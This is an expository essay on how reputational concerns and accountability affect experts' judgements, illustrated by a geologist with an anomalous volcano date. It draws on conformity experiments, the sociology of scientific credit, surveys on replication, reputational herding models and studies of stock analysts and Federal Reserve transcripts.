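In one choice, students picked between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and had a 2% chance of corroding and one that lasted 14 hours and had a 4% chance. Some students also saw an unavailable battery that lasted 10 hours and never corroded. This put the 12-hour battery in the middle, and 66% chose it. Others saw an unavailable battery that lasted 16 hours and had a 6% chance of corroding. This put the 14-hour battery in the middle, and only 40% chose the 12-hour one. Simonson had told everyone the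 range of values on the market, so the unavailable battery gave them little reason to revise their opinion of the other two.

The same thing could happen with dates for a volcano. Ana's figure of 600,000 years looks extreme next to the accepted figure of a million. If a conference speaker suggested 200,000 years without offering new evidence, Ana's figure would become the moderate one.

Simonson expected this compromise effect to be stronger among students who had to justify their choices, and in a pilot study with 147 students it was. For the main experiment, he told some students that their classmates would receive a booklet listing everyone's choices by name and might ask them for reasons. He promised the others confidentiality. Across all the products, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points. The increase was only 2.6 points larger among students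 who expected to be judged, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was statistically significant at Simonson's own university, where students took the warning more seriously, but that is weak support because the three universities together showed no clear effect. The preference for the middle is well supported, even in confidential choices, but the evidence that an audience strengthens it is mixed.

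Expecting to be judged had a clearer effect when one product was plainly better than another. Simonson offered students a beer rated 65 for quality at $1.90 a six-pack and one rated 75 at $2.80. He then added a third beer, also rated 75, at $3.10. The third beer is a worse deal than the second, and it has no bearing on whether the second beer's extra quality is worth another 90 cents. But adding it raised the share choosing the $2.80 beer from 73% to 87% among students who expected to be judged, and only from 64% to 67% among the others. The size of the effect varied between products, but on the whole, students who expected to be judged were more influenced by such comparisons. They could defend their choice by saying it was indisputably better than one of the alternatives.

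Simonson also asked 100 other students how a class would react to different choices. They thought that middle options would attract less criticism but would be no easier to justify. When asked whom they or the class would be more likely to criticise, 65 picked a person who tended to avoid middle options and 35 picked a person who tended to choose them. They also described people who habitually chose the middle as "wishy washy" and too eager to please. A scientist who always takes the moderate view may therefore attract less criticism but not win much admiration.

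### Public answers and private ones

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would agree with a group that was obviously wrong. Each participant joined six to eight people who were secretly working for Asch, and they took turns saying which of three lines matched another line. On some trials, all the assistants gave the same wrong answer. According to *The power of social influence*, his 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those trials, and 44 close replications produced an average of 25%.

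A more recent replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina found a rate of 35%. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* notes that participants in that study conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a recent critique of how social psychologists describe human nature, points out that most of the answers in Asch's experiments were independent and that some participants never conformed.

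To find out how much of this conformity was only outward, researchers let participants answer privately after hearing the group. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) reports that in one of Asch's own experiments, the rate of conforming errors fell from 43% in public to 12.5% in private. People who faced no group pressure made errors 1% of the time, so about a quarter of the errors due to group pressure remained when people answered privately. A later study found a smaller fall, from 58% to 33%.

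These experiments compared people who answered publicly with different people who answered privately. Someone who answers privately while everyone else speaks aloud may also feel like an outsider and resist the group. Sowden and colleagues therefore had the same 21 women answer both ways, and had three assistants type some of their own answers instead of saying them aloud. The women judged shades of grey on a scale from 1 to 99. When the assistants' answers were about 15 points too high or too low, the women's answers shifted towards them by about 4.3 points in public and 1.5 in private. Roughly a third of the shift therefore remained in private, though the sample is too small to give a precise fraction.

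The difference between public and private answers is good evidence that people say things they don't believe to avoid standing out. But the errors that remain in private may come from reasonable trust in others' judgment rather than from a wish for approval, since the agreement of three people with normal eyesight is evidence about a colour. Answers typed within seconds also couldn't reveal the slower self-persuasion seen in the debating experiments.

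### Judging the reasoning or the result

People can be judged on how they reached a conclusion, which psychologists call process accountability, or on whether it turned out to be right, which they call outcome accountability. Many psychologists have preferred process accountability because, in laboratory studies, people judged by results often thought less carefully or stuck with failing decisions.

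The advantage of process accountability may depend on the task. In the three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (2011), it led to better judgements than outcome accountability when participants could consider each clue separately and add up the results, but not when the clues had to make sense together. Ana's problem is more like the second kind of task, since what her young date means depends on the condition of the jar and on how the ash arrived. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports two further experiments, in which having to explain their reasoning made participants less confident but did not improve their judgements in either kind of task.

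Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer test in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. For ten months, more than a thousand volunteers forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a given date. They could answer up to 137 questions and revise their probabilities as news came in. The researchers randomly assigned them to be accountable for their accuracy, for following guidelines on good forecasting, for both, or for neither. One guideline was to look up how often similar events had happened.

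Chang and colleagues found that forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who weren't. Forecasters accountable for their results were more accurate than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for their reasoning wrote explanations that helped other forecasters more. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for their reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for their results. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that accountability for reasoning might have been more effective with different guidelines.

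The tournament gave forecasters little to gain from sounding sensible, because their forecasts would soon be checked against events. It is harder to hold people accountable for outcomes elsewhere. Tetlock and Mellers ask how one should grade an expert who thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years but not within five. It collapsed in 1991, so the expert was wrong about the timing but closer to the truth than most colleagues. People also learn to manipulate their scores. Managers at Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose every year, altered the timing of shipments to make growth look steady. Forecasters could similarly raise their scores by asking for easier questions.

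Under process accountability, people may put their effort into looking rigorous. A reviewer who shares the author's assumptions may approve a careful-looking argument without noticing that it is wrong. Tetlock and Mellers add that a record of accurate predictions can protect dissenters, whose colleagues may otherwise dismiss an unpopular conclusion as a sign of poor method.

### Peer review, seminars and newspaper columns

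Nobody in these experiments was writing a scientific paper or a newspaper column, so to apply the results to intellectual life, we have to judge which of the experimental conditions it most resembles.

Peer review has several features of the condition that encourages self-criticism. The referees are usually anonymous experts, and they examine an author's methods before anyone knows whether later research will confirm her conclusion. If she thinks about their objections while planning a study, she may design a better one. In a small field, though, she can often guess what the referees believe. Ana knows that nearly every volcano specialist accepts the old date, so her situation is closer to that of the participants who knew their partner's politics. She will also have committed herself in writing by the time the referees' reports arrive, so her reply is likely to be more defensive than anything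 she wrote in her notebook.

The effect of a seminar depends heavily on its timing. A speaker who presents a finished paper to colleagues she knows well has reasons both to agree with them and to defend what she has written. If she presented a plan before seeing any data, their questions would come early enough to affect her thinking. The audience is also under pressure to conform, since people comment aloud in turn, and a student who speaks last has already heard the professors. Asch's results suggest that written comments collected before the discussion would be more candid.

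A newspaper columnist works under worse conditions than either. She generally knows what her regular readers think, and few of them can check a technical claim, so she has reason to please them. She has often taken a public position on the subject already, which gives her reason to defend it. Unlike the forecasters in the tournament, she can also make predictions too vague to score.

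## What earns scientists and public intellectuals a reputation for good judgement?

In the accountability experiments, the researchers chose the audience, but scientists and columnists have several audiences at once, which may admire different things. The direction of any distortion therefore depends on what earns respect, which historians, sociologists and psychologists have studied in different ways.

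### A gentleman's word

In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), the historian Steven Shapin argues that the natural philosophers of seventeenth-century England decided whom to believe by borrowing existing rules about whose word counted. Few of them could repeat a difficult experiment, so they had to rely on reports. People supposed that a gentleman had no reason to lie because he had his own income, and doubting his word was an insult that could lead to a duel. Servants and tradesmen depended on others for their living, and people gave their testimony less weight.

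Shapin's main example is the chemist Robert Boyle, who brought the manners of a gentleman into science. Boyle wrote modestly, separated his observations from his explanations of them, and avoided claiming certainty. This let gentlemen disagree about causes without calling one another liars. Such restraint helped make a person believable in this community.

Shapin's evidence comes from letters, books on manners and records of particular disputes. He argues that trust in people shaped theories indirectly, by deciding which reports counted as facts that theories had to fit. He does not try to show whether the trusted reports were more accurate than the others. This kind of history also cannot measure how much a gentleman's rank helped him, because nobody sent the Royal Society the same observation once under a gentleman's name and once under a commoner's.

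### Merton's norms

The sociologist Robert Merton thought modern scientists considered it improper to judge a claim by its author's rank. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he described four norms that scientists feel bound by. Universalism requires them to judge claims by impersonal standards, whatever the author's race, nationality or class. "Communism", his term for common ownership of findings, requires them to publish their results. Disinterestedness forbids them to put personal gain ahead of knowledge. Organised scepticism requires them to suspend judgement and test every belief against evidence and logic.

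Since discoveries belong to everyone, a discoverer can own only recognition and esteem. Merton used this to explain why scientists fight bitterly over who was first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. A scientist gets no recognition for finding what someone else has already found, so scientists have a strong reason to seek novelty even in a community that follows all of Merton's four norms.

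Merton attributed what he called the "virtual absence of fraud" in science to checks by expert colleagues, and did not think scientists were unusually honest. On his account, scientists accept theories based on evidence and logical consistency, and ambition does little damage because rivals expose false claims. Scientists who want a good reputation then have an incentive to be accurate, at least when colleagues can check their work.

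Merton inferred the norms of science from what scientists wrote and from their anger when others broke the rules. After ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed a patriotic manifesto in 1914, researchers on both sides accused the enemy's scientists of nationalist bias and dishonesty. Merton argued that the accusations made sense only if everyone accepted that science should be free of nationalism. The accusations are good evidence of what scientists thought they should admire, but people who break a rule themselves can still accuse others of breaking it. Merton also gave no figures for fraud, and some ecologists and psychologists have admitted leaving out unwelcome results, which suggests that colleagues fail to notice a good deal of such behaviour.

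### Credibility as capital

From 1975, the French philosopher Bruno Latour spent nearly two years watching hormone researchers at the Salk Institute in California. *Laboratory Life* (1979), which he wrote with the sociologist Steve Woolgar, reports that these scientists hardly ever appealed to norms and talked more like investors. One valued an instrument because it could bring him ten papers a year, and another wanted to stay in a field where the laboratory had already "invested a lot".

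Latour and Woolgar distinguish two kinds of credit. Credit as reward is recognition, such as a prize, for something a scientist has already done. Credibility lets her keep doing science, because others believe her data and trust her with money and equipment. The researchers they studied talked constantly about who deserved credit for past work. But when Latour and Woolgar asked twenty of them why they had chosen their laboratory, problem or method, none mentioned this kind of credit.

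Credibility grows in a cycle. A grant pays for staff and equipment, which produce data. The scientist turns the data into arguments and the arguments into papers, and the papers bring recognition that helps her win the next grant. A researcher whom the book calls Dietrich had spent ten years at this without winning any awards, and other scientists cited him fewer than eight times a year. If he wanted rewards, he had failed, but he had gained credibility by training at a prestigious university, becoming an authority on one enzyme and moving into a fashionable field. German institutions were now offering him laboratory space, technicians and independence.

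According to Latour and Woolgar, scientists value colleagues whose results they can use. Their example is a doctor studying diabetes who can't separate the effects of insulin from those of another hormone, glucagon. If someone tells him about a substance that suppresses glucagon, he immediately uses it in his experiments and only later thinks of thanking the discoverer. This gives scientists a reason to care whether a colleague's findings are true, since a false one would waste their time.

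Latour and Woolgar use a laboratory scene to show that scientists judge a person and a claim together. A researcher prepares to inject a rat with a substance that a colleague in New York has described as highly active. He doesn't trust the colleague, so he bets that the rat won't react, and it doesn't. But Latour and Woolgar add that a reaction would have raised the colleague's credibility, so his reputation depended partly on the result.

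Scientists could also gain credibility by siding with a prominent colleague. Another researcher had supported a prominent scientist's results when many people dismissed them as garbage, and the scientist returned the favour by inviting him to meetings. The invitations rewarded his support and would have been just as useful to him if the results had been wrong.

Latour and Woolgar write that scientists pick up and drop hypotheses "as the circumstances demand" to keep the cycle moving. They also refuse to explain a statement's acceptance by its truth, because scientists treat something as real only after the argument about it has ended. The rat fits this position awkwardly, since its failure to react could end an argument.

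Their evidence is detailed, but it comes from one laboratory. They suspected that the scientists gossiped about credit because it seemed like something a sociologist would want to hear about. They also admit that they could not tell whether the talk of investment revealed the scientists' motives or only gave convenient justifications for what the scientists had done.

In a 1975 essay, Pierre Bourdieu, another French sociologist, had already compared scientists to investors. He held that they compete for scientific capital, authority that combines technical ability with social power. In his view, choosing a theory is partly a career strategy. A newcomer can extend established ideas for a fairly safe and modest return, or attack them and gain a great deal if she wins. Bourdieu thought this struggle could still produce knowledge, because a scientist's competitors have the skill to refute her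 and she can defeat them only with good arguments.

Bourdieu argued mainly from theory and from his studies of other fields, such as education and art. Latour and Woolgar complain that he ignored the content of science and so never explained how technical ability turns into social power. His account still suggests who can risk being unorthodox. Philosophers have since modelled mathematically how pursuing credit leads scientists to spread out across rival theories.

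Hessels, Franssen and colleagues (2019), in *Variation in Valuation*, interviewed about ten people in each of four highly successful research groups in the Netherlands. They found the credibility cycle in all four, but different activities earned recognition. In some fields it came mainly from journal articles, while in others speaking at conferences or serving the academic community also earned a good deal. In the social science group, researchers gained credibility by finding something. An associate professor there said that most journals don't want research without significant results, and that researchers who find nothing start to think about what other factors might matter. Since all four groups were successful, the study can't show whether other researchers followed the same strategies and failed.

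The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina objected that people often act without calculating the results. Hessels and colleagues reply that the cycle describes the steps of a research career and needn't describe anyone's conscious plans. This makes their version easier to accept, but it also means that a career that looks like a series of investments is no evidence that the scientist chose her theories to advance it.

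### Asking people whom they admire

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to compare two imaginary scientists, one who produced boring but certain results and one who produced exciting but uncertain ones. Respondents generally thought the scientist with certain results was smarter, more ethical and more likely to get and keep a job. They tended to think the one with exciting results was more creative and more likely to be celebrated.

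The same people then read about Researcher X, who had published an interesting result. They rated X's ability, X's ethics and the chance that the result was true, then rated all three again after each of eight possible sequels. Most of the sequels involved an attempt to replicate the result by repeating the study.

When another researcher replicated X's result, ratings of X's ability and ethics rose by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. When X tried to replicate it, failed and published the failure, people became less confident that the result was true, but their ratings of X's ability rose by about as much (0.26) and their ratings of X's ethics rose by more (0.44). If X dismissed the failure, ratings of ability fell by 0.34 and ratings of ethics by 0.29.

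X's ratings fell most when X published the result and moved on to other questions. The ability rating fell by half a standard deviation and the ethics rating by 0.40, although nobody had found anything wrong with the result.

When another researcher failed to replicate X's finding, X's ratings rose if X accepted that the finding might be wrong or ran a new study to learn why the results differed. They fell otherwise, especially if X criticised the replication. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, a later paper discussing this survey, therefore concludes that researchers' worries about failed replications may be well founded. Both readings are reasonable, since a failed replication can hurt or help a scientist's reputation depending on how the scientist responds.

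Ebersole and colleagues gave the same questions to 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers. The researchers broadly agreed with the public, though they were more forgiving when X moved on to other work. By wide margins, they considered the boring scientist better and more ethical but thought the exciting one was more likely to get a job, keep it and become celebrated. They were more than twice as likely to say they *should* be like the boring scientist as the exciting one, but only slightly more likely to say they would *rather* be.

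These researchers seem to distinguish between respect and success. A scientist who repeats her own work may earn her colleagues' trust and still lose a job to someone with a more exciting list of publications. But the survey measured what researchers think employers reward and did not follow anyone's career. The samples of researchers and students were also small and unrepresentative. Respondents considered different versions of what happened next, one after another and with nothing at stake, so they could easily see which behaviour they were supposed to admire.

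*Scientific Utopia* (Nosek, Spies and Motyl, 2012) describes an experiment in which Nosek and Motyl asked 1,979 people to match shades of grey. Political moderates did so more accurately than people on the far left or right, which suggested that extremists literally see the world in black and white. Publishing such a striking result would have helped Motyl, who was about to look for a job. But he and Nosek first repeated the experiment with 1,300 people, and the effect disappeared.

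The two men did not publish the original result. Nosek and colleagues say that any temptation to ignore the second experiment disappeared because the other members of their laboratory knew about it. The two men were accountable to those colleagues, who cared about replication, but a journal editor would never have known about the second experiment. The paper also cites a 1990 survey in which 94% of journal editors agreed that their policies did not list replications as research they encouraged. Many editors considered replications a waste of space.

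### Is it costly to admit a mistake?

Scientists act on the penalties they expect, even if those expectations are wrong. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to replicate a finding, either one of their own that they were proud of or someone else's. In half of each group's scenarios, the original scientist then wrote online that the finding seemed to be wrong, and in the other half the scientist continued to defend it.

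Participants then rated the damage to the scientist's reputation from 1 to 5, including whether people would suspect bad research practices or avoid collaborating. Those who imagined their own finding failing to replicate gave an average rating of 2.87, while those who judged someone else gave 2.24. The difference is about one standard deviation, and Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate how much a failed replication will hurt them.

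The wording of the questions weakens this conclusion. Participants who imagined their own finding predicted what "other scientists" would think, while those who imagined someone else's finding said what they themselves would think. The second group may have described themselves as fairer than they are, in which case the pessimists could be right about their colleagues.

Among just the participants who judged someone else, the average damage was still lower when the scientist admitted being wrong (2.09) than when the scientist didn't (2.38). So a scientist whose finding fails to replicate probably loses less by conceding than by resisting, at least when colleagues know nothing else about the dispute.

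The study offers little evidence that scientists misjudge how much such an admission would harm their reputation. Participants seemed to get the direction of the effect wrong on only one of five measures, suspicion of the scientist's other work. They tended to expect more suspicion if they admitted the error, but reported less suspicion of other people who did so. One such result among five measures could be due to chance. Fetterman and Sassenberg also recruited many participants through Twitter during a heated argument about replication, and these people may have been unusually sympathetic to scientists who admit mistakes.

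Neither survey asked about someone in Ana's position. Researcher X's result was "interesting", but respondents had no reason to think it contradicted what nearly every specialist believed. People may admire a scientist who doubts her own finding but think less of one who checks her samples, finds nothing wrong and concludes that everyone else is mistaken.

### Winning attention in public

Merton expected the checks on scientists to weaken when they address the public. He wrote that laypeople often can't distinguish genuine scientific claims from false ones, so a person who appeals to them has more opportunity to abuse the authority of science. False claims may even seem more plausible to laypeople, because such claims can stay closer to common sense and popular prejudice.

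The philosopher Neil Levy's article *Intellectual Virtue Signalling* (2023), which blames status-seeking for the prominence of contrarian opinions, also describes what this public competition rewards. Some people who had never mentioned Ukraine before Russia invaded it in 2022 were soon posting long threads about Vladimir Putin's real motives. Levy calls them instant experts. They often work hard, and what they write may be clever and informative.

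Levy argues that instant experts behave this way because attention is scarce. Anyone can post a slogan, so it proves little about its author, whereas an intricate argument demonstrates intelligence. The argument also has to be new, because readers can find the mainstream view anywhere and have no special reason to follow someone who repeats it. Instant experts therefore have to disagree with the experts, and do it quickly, before somebody else takes the same unorthodox position. Humility is a poor strategy for them, because if they defer to a specialist, their audience will turn to the specialist instead.

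Levy thinks nearly all academics want recognition, so that desire can't be the whole problem. To win recognition in a university, they usually have to spend years learning a subject, gather evidence carefully and cite other people's work, though he accepts that universities enforce these standards imperfectly. In public debate, people can win recognition before they have learned very much.

Levy suggests being suspicious of anyone who comments quickly and at length on many unrelated subjects, without relevant expertise, and usually takes the contrarian side. An economist who discusses the cost of lockdowns and then the effect of sanctions is less suspect, because economics bears on both. He warns that this test will miss many people and can't establish anyone's motives with confidence.

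One objection to Levy is that the behaviour he describes displays arrogance, so the word "virtue" is out of place. Levy agrees that arrogance and bad consequences are what make the behaviour objectionable. He keeps the idea of signalling because the wish to look insightful and independent explains why people put so much unpaid work into the threads.

Critics might also say that the public benefits from clever outsiders, even if most of them are wrong. Levy replies that people have limited attention, and that instant experts take some of it away from real ones. He adds that, across a range of subjects, views that contradict the experts are less likely to be true. This second point is weaker if the experts agree mainly because dissent would hurt their careers.

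Another objection is that journalists do the same thing, since they have to learn about a new subject every time the news changes. Levy distinguishes reporters, who pass on what they have checked and what other people think, from columnists, who offer their own opinions. He accepts that some columnists are instant experts. He thinks those with a secure position at a famous newspaper may behave better because they don't need contrarian opinions to attract readers.

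Levy gives no data on how often people behave this way or how much attention they win, so his claim that contrarians have an advantage is plausible but untested. It also seems to conflict with the columnist's incentive to please regular readers, though a writer can sometimes do both. A writer who attacks the experts may be telling her followers what they already believe, in which case she looks brave but risks little.

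*Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility* argues that people without expertise often appear to have intellectual virtues, while real experts often appear to have intellectual vices. For example, a specialist who refuses to debate an amateur may look closed-minded when she has only heard the argument many times before. If she agrees to the debate to improve her image, she may make the amateur look like her equal.

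Ana's closest colleagues might trust her most if she described the ash layer's young date as a puzzle and promised to collect more samples, much as climate scientists may gain trust by avoiding alarming conclusions. A prestigious journal or a hiring committee might be more impressed if she presented the layer as evidence of an undiscovered eruption. On a podcast, she would probably attract more followers by announcing that geologists have misunderstood volcanoes for decades. The same wish for respect could therefore lead her to understate her evidence to one audience and exaggerate it to another.

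## Why would an expert report the accepted view against the evidence in hand?

Whether Ana gains more by playing her result down or up depends partly on what her colleagues then infer about her ability. Economists have modelled this kind of inference since 1990, when Scharfstein and Stein argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that investment managers may ignore what they privately know and copy one another to protect their reputations. In this behaviour, called reputational herding, people report what others report because disagreeing would make them look less able.

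Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006) studies the problem more generally. "Cheap talk" is an economist's term for statements that take no money or effort to make. In the model, an expert receives some evidence and makes a report. She has no stake in which answer is true, but she wants listeners to think her evidence is usually good.

### A worked example

In a milder version of Ana's dispute, everything known before her work makes the old date 80% probable. Her samples can point either to the old date or to a later eruption. Half of all geologists are good and get the right answer 90% of the time. The other half are poor and get it 50% of the time. Nobody, including Ana, knows which kind she is, so her result has a 70% chance of being right.

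It points to a later eruption. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the old date should fall from 80% to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

She can therefore honestly say that the old date is still more likely. But her colleagues want to know what her samples showed, and she has a reason to lie about that.

Suppose her colleagues assume that reports are honest and nobody will ever learn the truth. A good geologist gets a contrary result 26% of the time, either because the old date is right and she errs (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08) or because it is wrong and she doesn't (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). A poor one gets a contrary result 50% of the time. The probability that a dissenter is good is therefore 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or 0.34. For someone who reports the old date, it is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or 0.60.

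Ana's colleagues are being fair, because the accepted view is usually right and good geologists contradict it less often. But Ana can raise her rating from 34% to 60% by misreporting her samples, and so can everyone else with a contrary result. Once her colleagues realise this, they can no longer assume that reports are honest. Everyone reports the old date, so the reports contain no information and each geologist's rating stays at 50%.

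This silence is stable because if one geologist broke it and her colleagues believed her, they would rate her at 34% while everyone else stayed at 50%. Yet geologists as a group lose the evidence and gain nothing in return, because their average rating would also be 50% if they were all honest.

### When the truth comes out later

Now suppose another team will settle the date in a few years, and Ana's colleagues will compare the answer with her report. If they still assume reports are honest, they will give a geologist who turns out to be right a 64% chance of being good (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5)), and one who turns out to be wrong a 17% chance (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5)). Ana must weight these ratings by her own belief about the volcano. The table shows the average rating she can expect after a contrary result.

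| | Old date 60% probable beforehand | Old date 80% probable beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's own confidence in the old date after her result | 39% | 63% |
| Her rating if the truth never emerges and she dissents | 46% | 34% |
| Her rating if the truth never emerges and she agrees | 54% | 60% |
| Her average rating if the truth emerges and she dissents | 46% | 34% |
| Her average rating if the truth emerges and she agrees | 35% | 47% |

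If the old date was only 60% probable to begin with, the prospect of discovery makes honesty the better choice, since her average rating is 46% if she dissents and 35% if she falsely agrees. If it was 80% probable, she still does better by agreeing, with an average of 47% against 34% for dissenting. In both cases, the prospect of discovery lowers the average rating for false agreement but doesn't raise the one for honest dissent, and at 80% the drop is too small to make dissent the better choice.

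Ottaviani and Sørensen show that in this two-answer model honest reporting can last only if the probability of the accepted view is no higher than the average expert's accuracy, here 70%. Above that limit, the accepted view remains more likely than not even after a contrary result, so agreeing with it is still the expert's best chance of being right. Better methods raise the limit. If geologists were right 85% of the time on average, Ana could report honestly when the accepted view had an 80% chance of being true, but not at the odds of 99 to 1 in the original story. The prospect of being found out therefore protects dissent on open questions but not on settled ones, where contrary evidence is rarest and researchers most need to hear of it.

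Ottaviani and Sørensen note that suitable payments could restore honesty. With the old date at 80%, dissent lowers Ana's expected rating by about 13 points. A geologist whose samples supported the old date would lose about 38 points by claiming the opposite. A bonus of between 13 and 38 points for contrary findings would therefore make both report honestly. A journal's preference for surprising results might serve as such a bonus, but if it were too strong, geologists with ordinary results would start to report surprising ones.

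### From one report to a consensus

The accepted view may itself be a product of herding. Scharfstein and Stein imagined two managers who decide in turn, the second knowing what the first did. Suppose geologists report in turn in the same way, and the old date starts with a 60% probability of being right. The first geologist honestly reports samples that support it. The probability rises to 78%, above the limit, so the second geologist reports the old date whatever she finds. Her report adds no information, the probability stays at 78%, and the third geologist is in the same position. After ten papers the field is unanimous, but only the first paper is informative. If the second and third geologists had both found contrary evidence and published it, the probability would have fallen to 39%.

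Scharfstein and Stein thought that this herding required good managers to make the same mistakes. If good managers tend to see the same thing, whether it is right or wrong, then two managers who disagree both look worse, and being wrong together hurts a manager's reputation less than being wrong alone. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that shared mistakes were needed only because of a special assumption. In the volcano example, this assumption amounts to giving the old date a starting probability of exactly 50%. The first report then raises the probability to 70%, exactly the limit, and the second geologist has no preference until something tips her towards agreement. If the old date starts between 50% and 70% and the first report supports it, she herds without any shared mistakes.

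People who care only about being right can also copy one another. Economists call this statistical herding, and it happens when earlier choices are stronger evidence than a person's own observations. The second geologist in the example would still think the old date 60% probable after a contrary result, so she would choose it even if nobody were judging her. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that in simple cases like this the two kinds of herding produce the same choices, so imitation alone doesn't show that someone cares about reputation. However, only a geologist concerned about her reputation would have a reason to hide her contrary samples.

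### Shading a number

Most measurements produce a figure, not a yes or a no, so experts can shade their reports slightly. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete honesty is then impossible except in a few special cases, even if the truth will later become known. One exception is a question on which nobody has any prior opinion. Another is evidence that is either perfect or worthless, because a slightly altered figure would then have no chance of being exactly right.

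In the main examples, experts shift their reports towards the expected answer because an extreme figure looks like a noisy measurement. Suppose Ana's 600,000 years and the accepted figure of a million deserve equal weight, so her best estimate is 800,000. In one version of the model, with bell-shaped uncertainty, her best strategy is to claim that the samples themselves gave 800,000. A trusting reader would then average that with a million and get 900,000, counting the accepted view twice.

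Readers who understand her incentives wouldn't take the figure literally, so exact figures would lose their meaning. In *Professional Advice* (1999), an earlier paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen, an expert can credibly convey at most the direction of her evidence, not its strength. Ana could persuade her colleagues that the eruption was later than they thought, but not how much later.

None of this changes what Ana believes. In the worked example, she stays 63% confident in the old date and knows that her samples pointed the other way. Her colleagues know less than she does, but if they understand why she reports as she does, they aren't systematically misled. They discount her agreement and remain 80% confident. These models describe distorted reports. Ana's belief would become distorted only if she persuaded herself, as the debaters did, or forgot what she left out.

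### Experts who want to stand out

The models' result changes if experts know how good they are. A good geologist with a contrary result would be only 31% confident in the old date, while a poor one, who knows that her samples are worthless, would stay at 80%. If each named the date she thought more likely, only good geologists would dissent. Dissent would then prove ability, so poor geologists would start dissenting to look good.

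Ottaviani and Sørensen describe the equilibrium when the truth will come out. Good geologists always report contrary results, and poor ones do so just often enough that dissenting no longer gains them anything. With the numbers used here, good geologists dissent 26% of the time and poor ones about 19%. Before anyone learns the true date, a dissenter has a 58% chance of being good, compared with 48% for someone who agrees, so dissent now looks more impressive. Some dissenters privately think the accepted view is 80% likely to be right.

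Able experts have more reason to depart from the accepted figure, so their numerical estimates are further from it on average. An expert who wants to look able is therefore tempted to exaggerate how much their own estimate differs from it.

Prizes can also reward dissent. In *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen compare the reputational theory with one in which forecasters compete in a contest. Suppose ten geologists each name a date, and those who are right share a prize. Nine have named the old date. If Ana, the tenth, has no evidence of her own, joining them gives her an 80% chance of a tenth of the prize, or 8% of it on average. Naming the later date gives her a 20% chance of the whole prize, so she does better on average by dissenting, even though she expects to be wrong.

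The effect requires a contest of this sort. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that merely wanting to look better than one's rivals doesn't change the incentives, as long as the experts' errors are independent and the rewards don't all go to the winner.

Because the models make predictions in both directions, almost any behaviour could fit one of them. The theory is easier to test by asking who conforms. People at the start of their careers have the most to gain or lose from each judgement and have had little chance to find out how good they are, so they should stay closest to the accepted view.

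### Stock analysts

Employers can check a stock analyst's forecast of a company's earnings against other analysts' forecasts and, later, against the earnings the company announces. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts than experienced ones, who had been forecasting for at least three years. Inexperienced analysts were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. As the theory predicts, the inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus.

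A beginner who knows less than her colleagues may be sensible to stay close to the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also issued forecasts later and revised them more often, which gave them more chances to learn from others. The job losses are harder to explain this way. If the bolder of two equally accurate newcomers is more likely to lose her job, newcomers have a reason to conform besides knowing less, unless boldness accompanies some other fault that employers can see but that isn't recorded in the data.

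In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) found that bold forecasts were more common among analysts who had more experience, a better record of accuracy or a job at a larger firm. A secure reputation may have let these analysts say what they thought or, more simply, they may have had better information and so more reason to disagree.

Employers sometimes reward analysts for departing from the consensus in a direction that suits the firm. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Hong and Kubik report that accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious firms, but that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for shares that the analyst's own firm was helping to sell.

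Competition can also make analysts less cautious. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, treat analysts as rivals for places on an "All-star" list and for rewards within their firms. In data from 1991 to 2007, analysts who were behind partway through a contest made bolder forecasts during the rest of it than those who were ahead. The difference was greater when little time was left and when the analysts were inexperienced. Newcomers thus seem to follow the consensus in general but gamble when they are losing, presumably because they can't catch up by forecasting what everyone else does.

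### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the United States. Of its 19 members, 12 can vote at any one time. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members thought the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, while Congress was putting pressure on the committee, its members learned that typed transcripts of every meeting had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

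The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tested this in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, using the transcripts of 149 meetings from 1987 to 2006, about 5.5 million words. They counted remarks, questions and numbers, and measured what each member talked about with a statistical method that sorts words into topics.

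After 1993, members interacted less, relied more on prepared remarks and cited more figures. But the economy had changed too, and that alone might have altered the discussions. Hansen and colleagues therefore asked whether newer members changed more than experienced ones in the same meetings, since publicity should matter more to people whose reputations are less settled.

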